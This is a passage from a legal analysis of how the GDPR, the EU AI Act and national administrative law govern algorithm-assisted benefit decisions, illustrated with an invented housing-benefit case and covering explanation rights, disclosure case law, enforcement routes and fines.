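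But Article 111(2) creates a bigger problem for anyone who wants to exercise the right today. Its grace period for older systems covers all of "this Regulation", including Article 86, and all operators, including deployers. Every Annex III system in use in December 2026 counts as older. Read literally, the provision would give people no right to an explanation of decisions based on any of these systems, even if Article 86 formally applies already. People affected by an unchanged system intended for public authorities would have to wait until 2 August 2030.

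Read literally, Article 111(2) expressly preserves only the Act's prohibitions, so the AI literacy duty would, oddly, cease to apply to older high-risk systems but continue to apply to harmless ones. According to the accompanying recital, the grace period is meant to give providers enough time and let them keep selling existing models without further requirements or certification. A court could therefore conclude that it covers the rules on building and operating high-risk systems, not the right of a person affected by a decision. However, that interpretation is hard to reconcile with the words "this Regulation".

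The tenant's position depends on how courts read both provisions. If the municipality introduced its model in 2025 and has not changed it since, the right may exist already, or it may begin in December 2027 or August 2030. The text of Article 113 supports the view that it exists already, but the literal wording of Article 111(2) supports August 2030. The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 86 or mention it in its recitals. A cautious municipality would answer requests now, especially since the GDPR or the administrative duty to give reasons may require much of the same information.

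### The first references to the Court of Justice

The Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in disputes that have little to do with public administration. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), referred in November 2024, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025). The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), lists 17 questions, including whether consumers may learn which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice and whether a court may demand the source code.

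The case is a poor test of Article 86 because Annex III does not list phone billing, and a program that merely applies a tariff may not be an AI system. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the same court referred the dispute again in July 2025, but the Court of Justice rejected this second reference as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

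Another reference from Sofia, *DZI* (C-245/25), concerns a dispute between two insurers. An expert prepared a report for the court using software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asks whether Article 86 requires a full account of the algorithm or only that the expert checked the result. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, comments that a duty to disclose everything would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, but that without such a duty the software's licence would determine how much anyone could explain. It also doubts that the software is high-risk on a literal reading of the Act, because the expert is not a judicial authority.

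In May, Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither *Yettel Bulgaria* nor *DZI* could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". Smith was writing before the general starting date and the AI Omnibus, so the comment does not settle which reading of the date is right.

The last two questions in *DZI* could matter more to public bodies than the accident software. The Sofia court asks whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. If the municipality suspended a tenant's benefit shortly before Article 86 took effect and did not resume payment afterwards, the answer to the second question could decide whether the tenant may ask for an explanation.

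## What do administrative law and national courts require?

Administrative law normally requires the municipality in the invented case to give reasons for suspending a benefit, whether it used a learned model, a written rule or no software at all. The tenant therefore does not have to wait for the courts to settle when Article 86 starts to apply. Courts in several countries have used the duty to give reasons, and related rights to privacy and to see public documents, to decide what authorities must reveal about their algorithms.

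### The duty to give reasons

When giving reasons, the municipality would have to name the provision that lets it suspend payments and the facts that meet the provision's conditions. "Your score was 75" does not meet this requirement unless the statute makes a score above 70 a ground for suspension. Without such a rule, the municipality needs a fact from the file, such as a stated income that differs from the tax record.

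Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration, along with the right to be heard and the right to see one's file. The article applies only to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. However, the Court of Justice held in *H.N.* (C-604/12, 2014) that the right to good administration reflects a general principle of EU law, which also binds national authorities when they implement EU law. The principle therefore applies to a consulate that refuses a Schengen visa or an agency that reclaims an EU farm subsidy. A municipality that applies a purely national statute on housing benefit must follow its national code of procedure, which usually contains a similar duty to give reasons.

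EU case law requires an authority to explain its reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The reasons need not cover every fact and legal point. A decision that follows established practice needs less explanation than one that departs from it.

Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. The Court of Justice had already linked reasons to judicial review in *Heylens* (222/86) in 1987. French authorities had refused to recognise a football trainer's Belgian diploma, citing only a committee's unfavourable opinion, which also gave no reasons. The Court held that people must be able to decide with full knowledge of the relevant facts whether to go to court, and that the reviewing court must be able to demand the authority's reasons. An applicant told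 only that "the system classified your application as high-risk" has about as little information for making that decision as the trainer had.

A later case, *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (C-225/19 and C-226/19, decided in 2020), concerned reasons that came from outside the deciding authority. The Netherlands had refused two people visas because other member states objected, but had not told them which states or why. The Court required such a refusal to name the objecting state and the specific ground for the objection and, where appropriate, to give the essence of the reasons behind it. The judgment is about the EU's Visa Code and does not mention algorithms, but a tenant whose payments stop because of a ministry's risk score has the same problem as the visa applicants. The judgment therefore supports requiring the municipality to tell the tenant the essence of what the score was based on, at least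 if the score was decisive.

### Systems that change their own rules

The Court of Justice applied Article 47 to machine learning in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case on screening air passengers. The directive on passenger data allows authorities to check travellers against "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court reasoned that criteria are not pre-determined if the software can rewrite them. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, which quotes the judgment, this requirement rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

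The Court also objected more generally that AI technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had matched a particular passenger. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court saw that this could deprive people of the judicial protection that Article 47 guarantees. The Court added that opacity makes discrimination harder to challenge.

These two arguments do not cover the same systems. Most models that public bodies use stop learning once their developers have trained them, and a person can review a new version before the authority installs it. The argument about pre-determined criteria probably does not exclude such a model, although the Court's press release, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), could suggest a ban on all learned models because it puts "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems". The argument about opacity may exclude a model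 that has stopped learning if nobody can say why it matched a passenger. This argument is also easier to transfer to other fields, since it rests on the Charter, whereas the words "pre-determined criteria" come from one directive.

Under the judgment, authorities need not disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must enable the person to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. The person must be able to do so too, except where state security is at risk. This also makes sense for fraud detection, because an authority can keep its methods confidential during the procedure while the court can still review them.

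### When may a machine decide alone?

Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR allows EU or national law to authorise automated decisions. Germany, Finland, France and Italy have each set different limits on them.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has governed fully automated decisions since 1 January 2017, as the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling note. An authority may issue them only if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, according to the text in LexMea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose the consequence, for example whether to suspend a payment or ask for documents first. It has a margin of assessment if it applies an open-ended concept and the courts review the result only to a limited extent, as when it marks exams. The rule restricts full automation to cases in which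 the law already determines the answer. For example, a provision published by Gesetze Bayern allows broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically, subject to the same two limits.

The German rule protects benefit recipients less than it seems to. Housing benefit comes under the Social Code, and section 31a of Book X allows full automation unless something in the case calls for an official to handle it. That section does not exclude discretionary decisions. Ludwigs and Velling also point to older rules that exempt decisions made with automatic equipment from the hearing and the duty to give reasons, unless the circumstances of the case call for them. These rules date from a time when such equipment mostly did arithmetic. An authority that relied on them for the output of a machine-learning model would leave people without an explanation when they needed one. An authority that automates decisions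 must, however, consider relevant facts the person has stated that the automated procedure would miss.

Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to automate a decision only by using processing rules drawn up in advance from the applicable law. An official must first deal with any points that require individual consideration. The authority must tell people that the decision was automated, and anyone whose request it did not grant in full can normally ask for a free review by a human. A machine-learning model cannot make such decisions, because its weights are learned from past cases rather than derived from the statute.

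The Finnish legislature was responding to concerns about who is responsible for automated decisions. The constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, and in 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating assessments without an adequate legal basis and without making clear which official was responsible for them. If the rules are written in advance, the people who drafted and approved them can be held to account. A drawback of the restriction is that it also excludes learned models as simple as a small decision tree. It applies only to automated decisions, so an authority may still use a learned model to advise an official.

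France limits fully automated decisions by requiring authorities to be able to explain them. In 2018 parliament allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Opponents told the Constitutional Council that officials would be giving up their own judgement, and that with self-learning algorithms the administration would not know which rules it had applied. The Council upheld the law in June 2018 because the authority sets the rules and criteria in advance. It also held that the authority must understand the processing well enough to explain to people, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. It concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority controls and validates those changes.

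The Council also concluded that an authority may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. The law bars fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, and an authority dealing with an internal appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm again. France leaves more room than Finland for learned models, because a model can pass the Council's test if it no longer changes or if the authority approves its changes.

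Italy's rules came from the courts. Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* describes an early phase in which judges asked whether an algorithm was merely a tool and whether it could be used for discretionary decisions. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on a complaint from teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts without regard for their preferences, in some cases far from home (judgment 2270/2019). The court approved of automation for repetitive procedures with many cases. But it treated the algorithm as a legal rule in technical form, so the administration had to be able to explain it in ordinary language and the courts had to be able to review it fully.

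In December 2019, in a case on the transfer of teachers (judgment 8472/2019), the same court set out three principles. People must be able to learn that an algorithm was used and to understand how it works. The algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision, so a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The algorithm must also not discriminate. Unlike the German legislature, the court accepted algorithms in discretionary decisions too. It also refused to let software companies invoke confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency which that power requires.

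Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, has been in force since October 2025. It allows authorities to use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who takes the decision remains solely responsible for it. Authorities must also let people know how the AI works and keep its use traceable. An official with forty suspensions to sign in a morning would be responsible for any mistakes in them, but the law would not give that official more time to find them.

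### What the authority must tell people

French law contains the most detailed disclosure duty of these countries. It comes from a 2016 statute on digital government and, as Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) explains, applies whenever an authority bases an individual decision wholly or partly on an algorithm. The Défenseur is France's public ombudsman. The duty does not depend on personal data, and companies benefit from it as well. The decision must include a notice that the authority used an algorithm and that the person can ask for more information. On request, the authority must then disclose in an intelligible form:

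1. how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
2. which data it processed and where they came from;
3. the parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
4. the operations the algorithm carried out.

The third item can go beyond what the GDPR requires. In the earlier model with made-up weights, an applicant with an income mismatch who has moved three times scores 73. The authority would have to disclose that the three moves added 1.5 to the weighted sum, as much as the mismatch did. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a controller may be able to omit such figures if it explains in another way how it used the data.

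It is harder to supply weights for a complex model. The Défenseur cites the lawyer Winston Maxwell, who expects the exact weighting in machine learning to remain a mystery and thinks explanation methods can only approximate it. That is too sweeping for logistic regression, where developers can read the weights directly. They can also read the millions of weights in a large neural network, but none of these corresponds to a single fact such as income. The Défenseur concludes that using learned models even for partly automated decisions is questionable under current French rules. If courts agreed, the duty to explain would limit which models an authority may use to advise its officials, as well as which ones it may use for fully automated decisions.

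A French case about school places shows how disclosure can expose an error. The Affelnet system ranks pupils for places in upper secondary schools, partly by their marks. In 2021 it rejected all of one pupil's choices. Her parents were surprised because she had good marks, so they asked for the information behind the decision. They learned that the system had recorded a zero for her school results, and the education authority corrected the mistake. The Défenseur found no evidence that the commission meant to assist with these decisions had looked at the case. The parents could recognise the error without understanding the algorithm because they knew their daughter's marks, but they first had to suspect a mistake and ask.

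Dutch courts require authorities to disclose information without being asked. Environmental groups challenged permits based on results from AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project such as a livestock farm will deposit on protected nature areas. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on their own initiative. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the program would be a black box to the other side, which could not effectively contest its results and would be at a disadvantage in court. In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to property tax valuations, holding that a homeowner must be able to check the data and assumptions behind an automated valuation.

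The AERIUS judgment applies to a situation that neither EU regulation covers. The program evaluates nitrogen, so it does not profile anyone, and environmental permits are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The court based its judgment on the fact that the authority used the program's results against people who could not check them, so it did not need to ask how far officials had relied on the program.

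### Source code and secrecy

An explanation to one person does not show whether a program applies the law correctly to everyone else. Outsiders need access to the program itself to check this, and authorities often refuse it on grounds of security, intellectual property or fraud prevention.

In Spain, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether applicants qualify for a discount on their bills. The transparency organisation Civio found that BOSCO was denying the discount to people who were entitled to it, and asked for the source code. The National Court rejected the request. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the court relied on a government report that claimed, among other things, that someone who knew the code could attack the government's systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and access the tax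 agency's data.

The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed this in September 2025. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), it weighed the competing interests and ordered the government to hand over the code. The court treats access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, not merely as a principle to guide it. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) interprets the judgment to mean that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically shields an algorithm that affects people's rights. The litigation took seven years, which was far too long to help people who could not pay their electricity bills.

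Source code is especially useful for a program like BOSCO, which checks conditions laid down in law. A programmer can compare the code with the legal text and find the line that wrongly excludes someone. For a machine-learning model, the code may only show how to add up weighted facts. A reader also needs the weights to see which facts count against a person, and may need the training data to find out why the model learned those weights. An authority usually cannot publish the training data because it describes real people.

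The French family benefits agency, CNAF, has published such weights. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, describes a model that analyses data on more than 32 million people every month to select recipients for checks. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits raise the score. Fifteen organisations challenged the model before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, and ten more joined them in January 2026.

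France's commission on access to administrative documents had earlier supported disclosure only of versions of the model that the agency no longer used. It reasoned that people who knew the current model's variables and weights could adapt their behaviour to avoid checks. But the agency has since published the programs for its 2025 model, including the weights, according to a court brief by La Quadrature du Net. An annex lists each variable's odds ratio, the number by which the variable multiplies the odds of the predicted outcome. In the housing-benefit model with made-up weights, an income mismatch would have an odds ratio of e^1.5, or about 4.5. The claimants now use the published variables to argue that the model discriminates directly. The publication also makes it harder for other agencies to argue that a fraud model must be secret to work.

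The Dutch government had cited the same concern about evasion to justify keeping SyRI secret. It disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, and it did not inform people when the system had produced a report on them. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to strike a fair balance with the right to private life. The court could not establish what kind of model SyRI used, and nobody could rule out discrimination, which was a real danger because authorities had used the system only in problem neighbourhoods. Under the judgment, a state need not publish every indicator, but if it keeps them all secret, it must at least offer some other way to check the system, which the Dutch government had not done to the court's satisfaction.

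French legislation also lets universities keep secret the algorithms they use to rank applicants, to protect the confidentiality of admissions committees' deliberations. A students' union challenged this exception. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld it on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round, when the places have been filled, and state how far it used algorithms (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020).

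According to the Défenseur des droits, the Conseil d'État considers that an authority needs the owner's consent to release a document it does not own. A company that sells software to an authority could therefore block access to its code in France. The same company would have to accept transparency in Italy, and in Spain a court would weigh its interests against the public's.

### Does the older law already protect people better?

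Administrative law arguably protects people better than either regulation. It applies to AERIUS, building permits and decisions that an official has carefully reviewed, so nobody has to prove that a decision was solely automated or that a system is high-risk. It applies today, whereas most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not. It also provides a direct remedy, since a court can often annul a suspension that lacks proper reasons, while a right of access only gives the tenant information to start a dispute. The tenant may also care less about how the model works than about whether the facts justify stopping the rent money, which is what an administrative court examines.

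The protection is uneven. The German exemptions let authorities issue some automated decisions without giving reasons, and French law has few sanctions. A missing notice can make a decision void, but the Défenseur finds no penalty for authorities that fail to publish the rules of their main algorithms. Observers say most authorities have ignored this duty since 2016. An authority that selects someone for a check has usually not made a formal decision, so it does not have to give reasons for the selection.

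A more serious problem is that the stated reasons can be true and legally complete yet still hide the model's influence. The applicant with a score of 73 has moved three times and reported an income that differs from the tax record. A neighbour with the same mismatch who has not moved scores 38. The municipality suspends the applicant's payments but not the neighbour's. Its letter cites the income mismatch, which is real and a statutory ground for suspension, but does not disclose that the applicant would still be receiving payments if they had not moved.

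Officials have always had motives that never appear in their letters. An official may open a file because of a neighbour's tip or a hunch, and the decision is lawful if the facts in the file support it. The same argument is reasonable for a single decision made with a model's help, but a model applies the same criterion to every application, while a hunch affects only one official's files. If people who move often are mostly young, poor or from a minority, the result may be indirect discrimination across thousands of decisions, each with a valid reason. Detecting it requires comparing the decisions with one another or examining the model.

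The Défenseur has received few complaints about algorithms. It explains that people challenge the outcome instead, because they cannot directly see the automation or its possible biases. Courts can add to the problem. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, quotes an Italian Council of State judgment, number 4857, that distinguishes algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support a human decision. The court regards the latter as ordinary computer aids within a traditional procedure. This is reasonable if the official really does decide independently, but otherwise the three principles of 2019 do not cover the cases in which a model's influence is hardest to notice. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court avoided this result in the job-seeker case by asking how much the calculation influenced counsellors in practice.

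The duty to give reasons can reveal some of this influence. If the statute says that the municipality *may* suspend payments, the mismatch alone does not explain why it did so for one applicant and not for the neighbour. German law, for instance, expects the reasons for a discretionary decision to show the considerations behind it, which would include a score that changed the outcome. But this depends on the official's candour, and an official who copies a template or lets a language model draft the letter may not know what determined the outcome.

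Administrative law is often more useful than the GDPR or the AI Act for contesting a final decision. But it does little to help people discover that a model was involved, except where the legislature or the courts have added a specific duty of disclosure, as in France and the Netherlands. Elsewhere, the AI Act's duty to inform people about high-risk systems will partly fill this gap once it applies, because a tenant who knows about the score can ask the municipality, and later the court, what part it played.

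## Which rules apply to a given decision, and who enforces them?

The tenant in the invented case loses the same payment however the municipality reaches its decision, but the rules that protect them depend on the method. Suppose the income they stated differs from the tax record. The municipality might suspend the benefit in one of four ways:

1. A program suspends payment whenever the two figures differ by more than 10 per cent. Staff wrote this rule, and no official looks at the file.
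2. The learned model gives the application a score of 75, and the software suspends payment because the score is above 70.
3. The model gives the same score, but an official signs the suspension.
4. An official gives the file to a language model, which proposes a suspension and drafts the letter. The official signs it.

In the table, a "new" system is one that comes onto the market on or after 2 December 2027, or whose design changes significantly after that date.

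| | Fixed rule, no official | Learned score, no official | Learned score, official signs | Language model drafts, official signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Applies | Applies | Applies unless the official had a meaningful part | Applies unless the official had a meaningful part |
| GDPR right to an explanation | Applies | Applies | Uncertain if the official had a meaningful part | Uncertain if the official had a meaningful part |
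| AI Act oversight, December 2026 | No | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| AI Act oversight, after December 2027 | No | New systems | New systems | New systems that shape the outcome |
| Article 86, December 2026 | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Article 86, after December 2027 | No | New systems, where the GDPR leaves a gap | New systems, if the score counted enough | New systems that shape the outcome |
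| Duty to give reasons | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Where Article 22 applies, the municipality needs a statute that authorises the automated decision. The entries for the GDPR and the duty to give reasons are the same on both dates, unless the proposed GDPR amendment changes them. The AI Act may not change much for this tenant in December 2027 either, because the municipality already uses its model. Unless someone redesigns the model, the oversight duties will not apply until 2 August 2030.

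### The uncertain cells

If the official reviewed the file properly, the tenant can still ask for their personal data, including the score. But they may not be able to find out why it was 75, because some national courts limit the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act could fill this gap, but there is disagreement about when it takes effect and how much the score must have contributed to the decision for it to apply. It would add little when the software suspends payment by itself, because the GDPR already guarantees an explanation in that case and takes precedence.

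Whether the language model's use is high-risk depends on what the official asked it to do. If it read the file and proposed the suspension, it helped to evaluate the tenant's entitlement, which is a high-risk use. If the official had already written the decision and only wanted clearer wording, the system would probably qualify for one of the exemptions for minor tasks. The case is harder if the official types "suspend, income mismatch" and lets the model write the rest. The official chose the outcome, but the model supplied the reasons, which are part of the decision, so it did more than improve the wording of a finished decision. A cautious municipality would treat this use as high-risk.

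The duty to give reasons applies to all four variants, subject to national exceptions such as Germany's. But the municipality could send the same letter in every variant: "We have suspended your payment because your stated income differs from the tax record." The tenant would not know which column of the table applied to their case, or which rights to invoke.

### Gaps between the laws

If the municipality stopped automatic suspensions in January 2027 and gave its officials enough time to examine every file, it would no longer need an authorising statute, and the tenant would lose the safeguards that such a statute must contain. On the narrow reading, the tenant would also lose the GDPR's right to an explanation of the score. The AI Act's safeguards would not yet apply.

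Part of this is intended, since a reviewer who really considers the case provides much of the protection Article 22 is meant to secure. The gap is mostly in disclosure. The vendor does not yet have to tell the municipality how often the model is wrong, and outside countries with rules like France's, nobody clearly has to tell the tenant that a score influenced the official.

Fixed rules create a different gap. The municipality could replace its learned model with a staff-written points table that adds two points for each change of address and suspends payment at ten. People who move often would be treated much as before, but the AI Act would probably not apply. If an official reviewed each case properly, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply either, and the tenant would be protected only by administrative law and the GDPR's general rules.

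Excluding fixed rules from the AI Act is defensible because a court can compare them with the statute line by line. However, someone must first be able to see the rules, which took a lawsuit in the Spanish BOSCO case. The exclusion also gives vendors a reason to call their products rule-based. A company could train a model on old files, round its weights and have an employee type them into a table of points. The finished program would only add numbers, and an outsider could hardly tell that they came from machine learning.

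If a score leads only to an investigation and payments continue, the AI Act's oversight duties will cover the model, but Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act and the duty to give reasons may not apply.

### Complaints to a data protection authority

The tenant can complain free of charge to the national data protection authority about a breach of the GDPR, and the authority must investigate as far as appropriate. If the authority does not deal with the complaint, or does not report its progress or outcome within three months, the tenant can take the authority to court. The authority cannot award the housing benefit, but it can order the municipality to provide an explanation, bring its processing into line with the GDPR or stop using the model, as the Austrian authority tried to do with the job-seeker algorithm.

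The authority has some discretion even when it finds a breach. In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), a savings bank employee had looked up a customer's data without permission, and the bank had already disciplined her. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the authority need not impose a fine or another corrective measure if this is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the shortcoming. A municipality could make a similar argument if it has already replaced its automatic suspensions and reopened the old cases, but not if it has only promised to do so.

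A tenant who complains to the authority can sue at the same time, since the Court of Justice held in 2023 (C-132/21) that people may use both routes independently. MLex's *Austrian data watchdog receives EU court opinion* (2025) reports an Advocate General's opinion in a later Austrian case (C-414/24) that an authority cannot reject a complaint on the ground that a court is considering the same issue. The opinion does not bind the Court, but this approach would help a tenant who has to appeal quickly and also wants the authority to examine the model.

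### Complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act has its own supervisors, called market surveillance authorities, a type of authority that already checks whether products such as toys and machines comply with EU law. For AI used in policing, migration and justice, member states must give this role to the data protection authority or one with comparable independence. For AI used in benefits decisions, they have a freer choice, so the tenant may have to deal with two supervisors.

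Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, this includes legal persons, and complainants need no specific interest. A tenants' association or a newspaper could therefore complain about the housing-benefit model without finding a tenant willing to be named.

A complainant gets less under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The article sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a decision on their case. This suits a system for finding unsafe products, where one complaint may be the first of many, but it is of limited use to someone who wants their own suspension examined. The European Commission's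 *Recital 170* confirms that other remedies remain available.

The right to complain under Article 85 has applied since August 2026, but a complaint must concern a rule that already applies. The tenant could complain today about a prohibited practice, a failure to take AI literacy measures or, if Article 86 has taken effect, a refusal to provide an explanation. They could not yet complain that the official lacked the oversight training required by Article 26.

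Some countries may not have an authority ready to receive the complaint. Member states were supposed to designate these authorities by August 2025, but they were still presenting their work on appointing them at a meeting in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

Supervision of language models can be split between EU and national authorities. Under the European Union's AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a provider that developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, except in areas such as policing. The municipality using the system normally remains under national supervision. If the letter contains an invented fact, the national authority could examine how the official checked the draft, but it would have to ask the AI Office to investigate the company. The AI Office then has up to four months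 to say whether it will act.

### Access to the documentation

Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to documents about AI systems. An equality body with a model's test results might be able to show that the model disadvantages people who move often, which a single tenant cannot do.

These bodies must request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The original version of Article 77 would have let them ask a provider or deployer directly, as long as they informed the authority, but the AI Omnibus changed this shortly before the article began to apply on 2 August 2026. A body can request only material it needs for its mandate. If the documents do not show whether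 an infringement has occurred, it can still ask for technical tests of a high-risk system.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had reservations about the Commission's proposal. In a press release on their joint opinion, they supported simpler administration but not at the expense of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted the law to clarify the market surveillance authority's administrative role and leave data protection authorities' powers intact, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*.

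The final text largely meets the second request. The EU added that Article 77 does not limit powers under other laws, so a data protection authority can still use the GDPR to demand information directly from the municipality. The extra step matters more for an equality body without such powers, because it now depends on how quickly another authority acts. In exchange, the new version covers "information" as well as documentation, and the other authority has a duty to cooperate.

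For now, there may be little to request, because providers do not yet have to prepare the technical documentation for Annex III systems.

### Appeals in court

A tenant's most important remedy is usually an appeal against the suspension, because it can restore the payments. Many countries require the tenant to file an objection with the authority first. National law determines whether payments continue in the meantime, and the tenant may need to ask a court for an interim order.

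A tenant who waits for an explanation before objecting may miss the deadline to object. That deadline is normally one month in Germany and six weeks in the Netherlands, while the municipality has a month to answer a GDPR request and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. It is safer to object at once, request the explanation in the same letter and add further grounds when it arrives.

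National law determines whether a breach of Article 22 is enough to annul the suspension on appeal. Even if it is, the municipality can have an official examine the file and suspend payment again. The tenant may gain only a few weeks of payments if the income mismatch is real and the law requires a suspension, but will gain more if the official finds that the tax record was out of date.

The tenant can also sue the municipality under the GDPR and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, such as late fees on the rent. The AI Act contains no comparable right to compensation.

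### Fines against public bodies

In some countries, the data protection authority could not fine a municipality as the Dutch authority fined Uber, because Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each member state decide "whether and to what extent" public bodies may be fined. Germany generally exempts them. The Dutch authority can fine public bodies, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its processing of data on childcare benefit applicants.

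Belgium also exempts public authorities, and the pending case C-458/25 concerns how far such an exemption can go. *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view* (Rijo, 2026) traces the case to a school's online survey of pupils' well-being. A father complained in 2019 that the school had not informed parents or obtained their consent. The Belgian authority fined the private association that runs the school €2,000, later reduced to €1,000. The association argued that it counted as a public body because it provides subsidised education, and the dispute went back and forth between two Belgian courts before reaching the Court of Justice.

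On 10 September 2026, the Advocate General advised that Belgian law cannot protect the association from a fine. If the Court agrees, a private company that assesses benefit claims for a municipality could also be fined for a breach for which the municipality itself would not be fined. This would be an odd result for the tenant, but the opposite ruling would let member states extend the exemption to any organisation with enough public funding.

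Like the GDPR, the AI Act leaves fines on public bodies to the member states. Under Article 99(8), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each state must lay down "to what extent" authorities may impose them. The GDPR also says "whether". Because the AI Act omits that word, one could argue that member states must allow at least some fines, though a government could reply that the extent may be zero.

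Another weakness of Article 86 is that the duty to explain a decision is not among the duties whose breach carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover under the Act, although deployers' duties under Article 26 are. National law must also provide penalties for other infringements, so the penalty for ignoring a tenant's request may differ between countries.

One argument for exempting public bodies from fines is that a fine mostly moves money from one public budget to another and may leave less for the people who depend on the service. But a fine also attracts attention, and a municipality that risks losing part of its budget has a reason to check its software beforehand. Under draft guidelines that the EDPB adopted in September 2026, data protection authorities should presume that a breach deserves a fine unless it is minor, where the law allows fines. Where it doesn't, authorities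 can still issue reprimands, orders and bans, and an order to stop using the model may help the tenant more than a fine would.

### Guidance on how the laws interact

The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act. In November 2025, the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*, 2025). In June 2026, a draft had still not appeared but was expected soon, with a final version possible by the end of the year (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). As of early December 2026, neither body appears to have published a draft.

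An EDPB official told a conference that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Roccia also reports that authorities may be able to combine the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in one document. That would save the municipality some work, but the tenant would benefit more from examples of when an official's review takes a decision outside Article 22 and what the municipality must then explain. The guidelines could clarify both points, but they cannot make the AI Act apply sooner or extend the Act to fixed rules.

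## Can a model's output be explained so that people understand it?

Even if the tenant in the invented case has a right to an explanation, the explanation helps only if it suits the tenant's purpose. To understand the outcome, the tenant needs to know which facts raised the score above 70. To check it for error, they also need the values the municipality recorded, such as the number of moves and the date each document arrived. To contest the suspension legally, they need grounds for changing it, such as proof that a recorded fact is wrong or an argument that the statute does not let the municipality count that fact.

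In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan distinguishes global explanations, which cover a whole model, from local explanations, which cover a single decision. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), policy texts often don't specify which kind they require. The tenant mostly needs a local explanation.

### A score that adds up

Suppose the municipality's model simply adds points. Every application starts with 20. This tenant gets 25 more for changes of address, 18 for irregular income and 12 for a missing document:

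20 + 25 + 18 + 12 = 75

The municipality can put these four numbers, which are the whole calculation, in its letter. It can also explain that with the missing document, the score would have been 63 and payments would have continued. This counterfactual explanation is short and shows the tenant something they can do.

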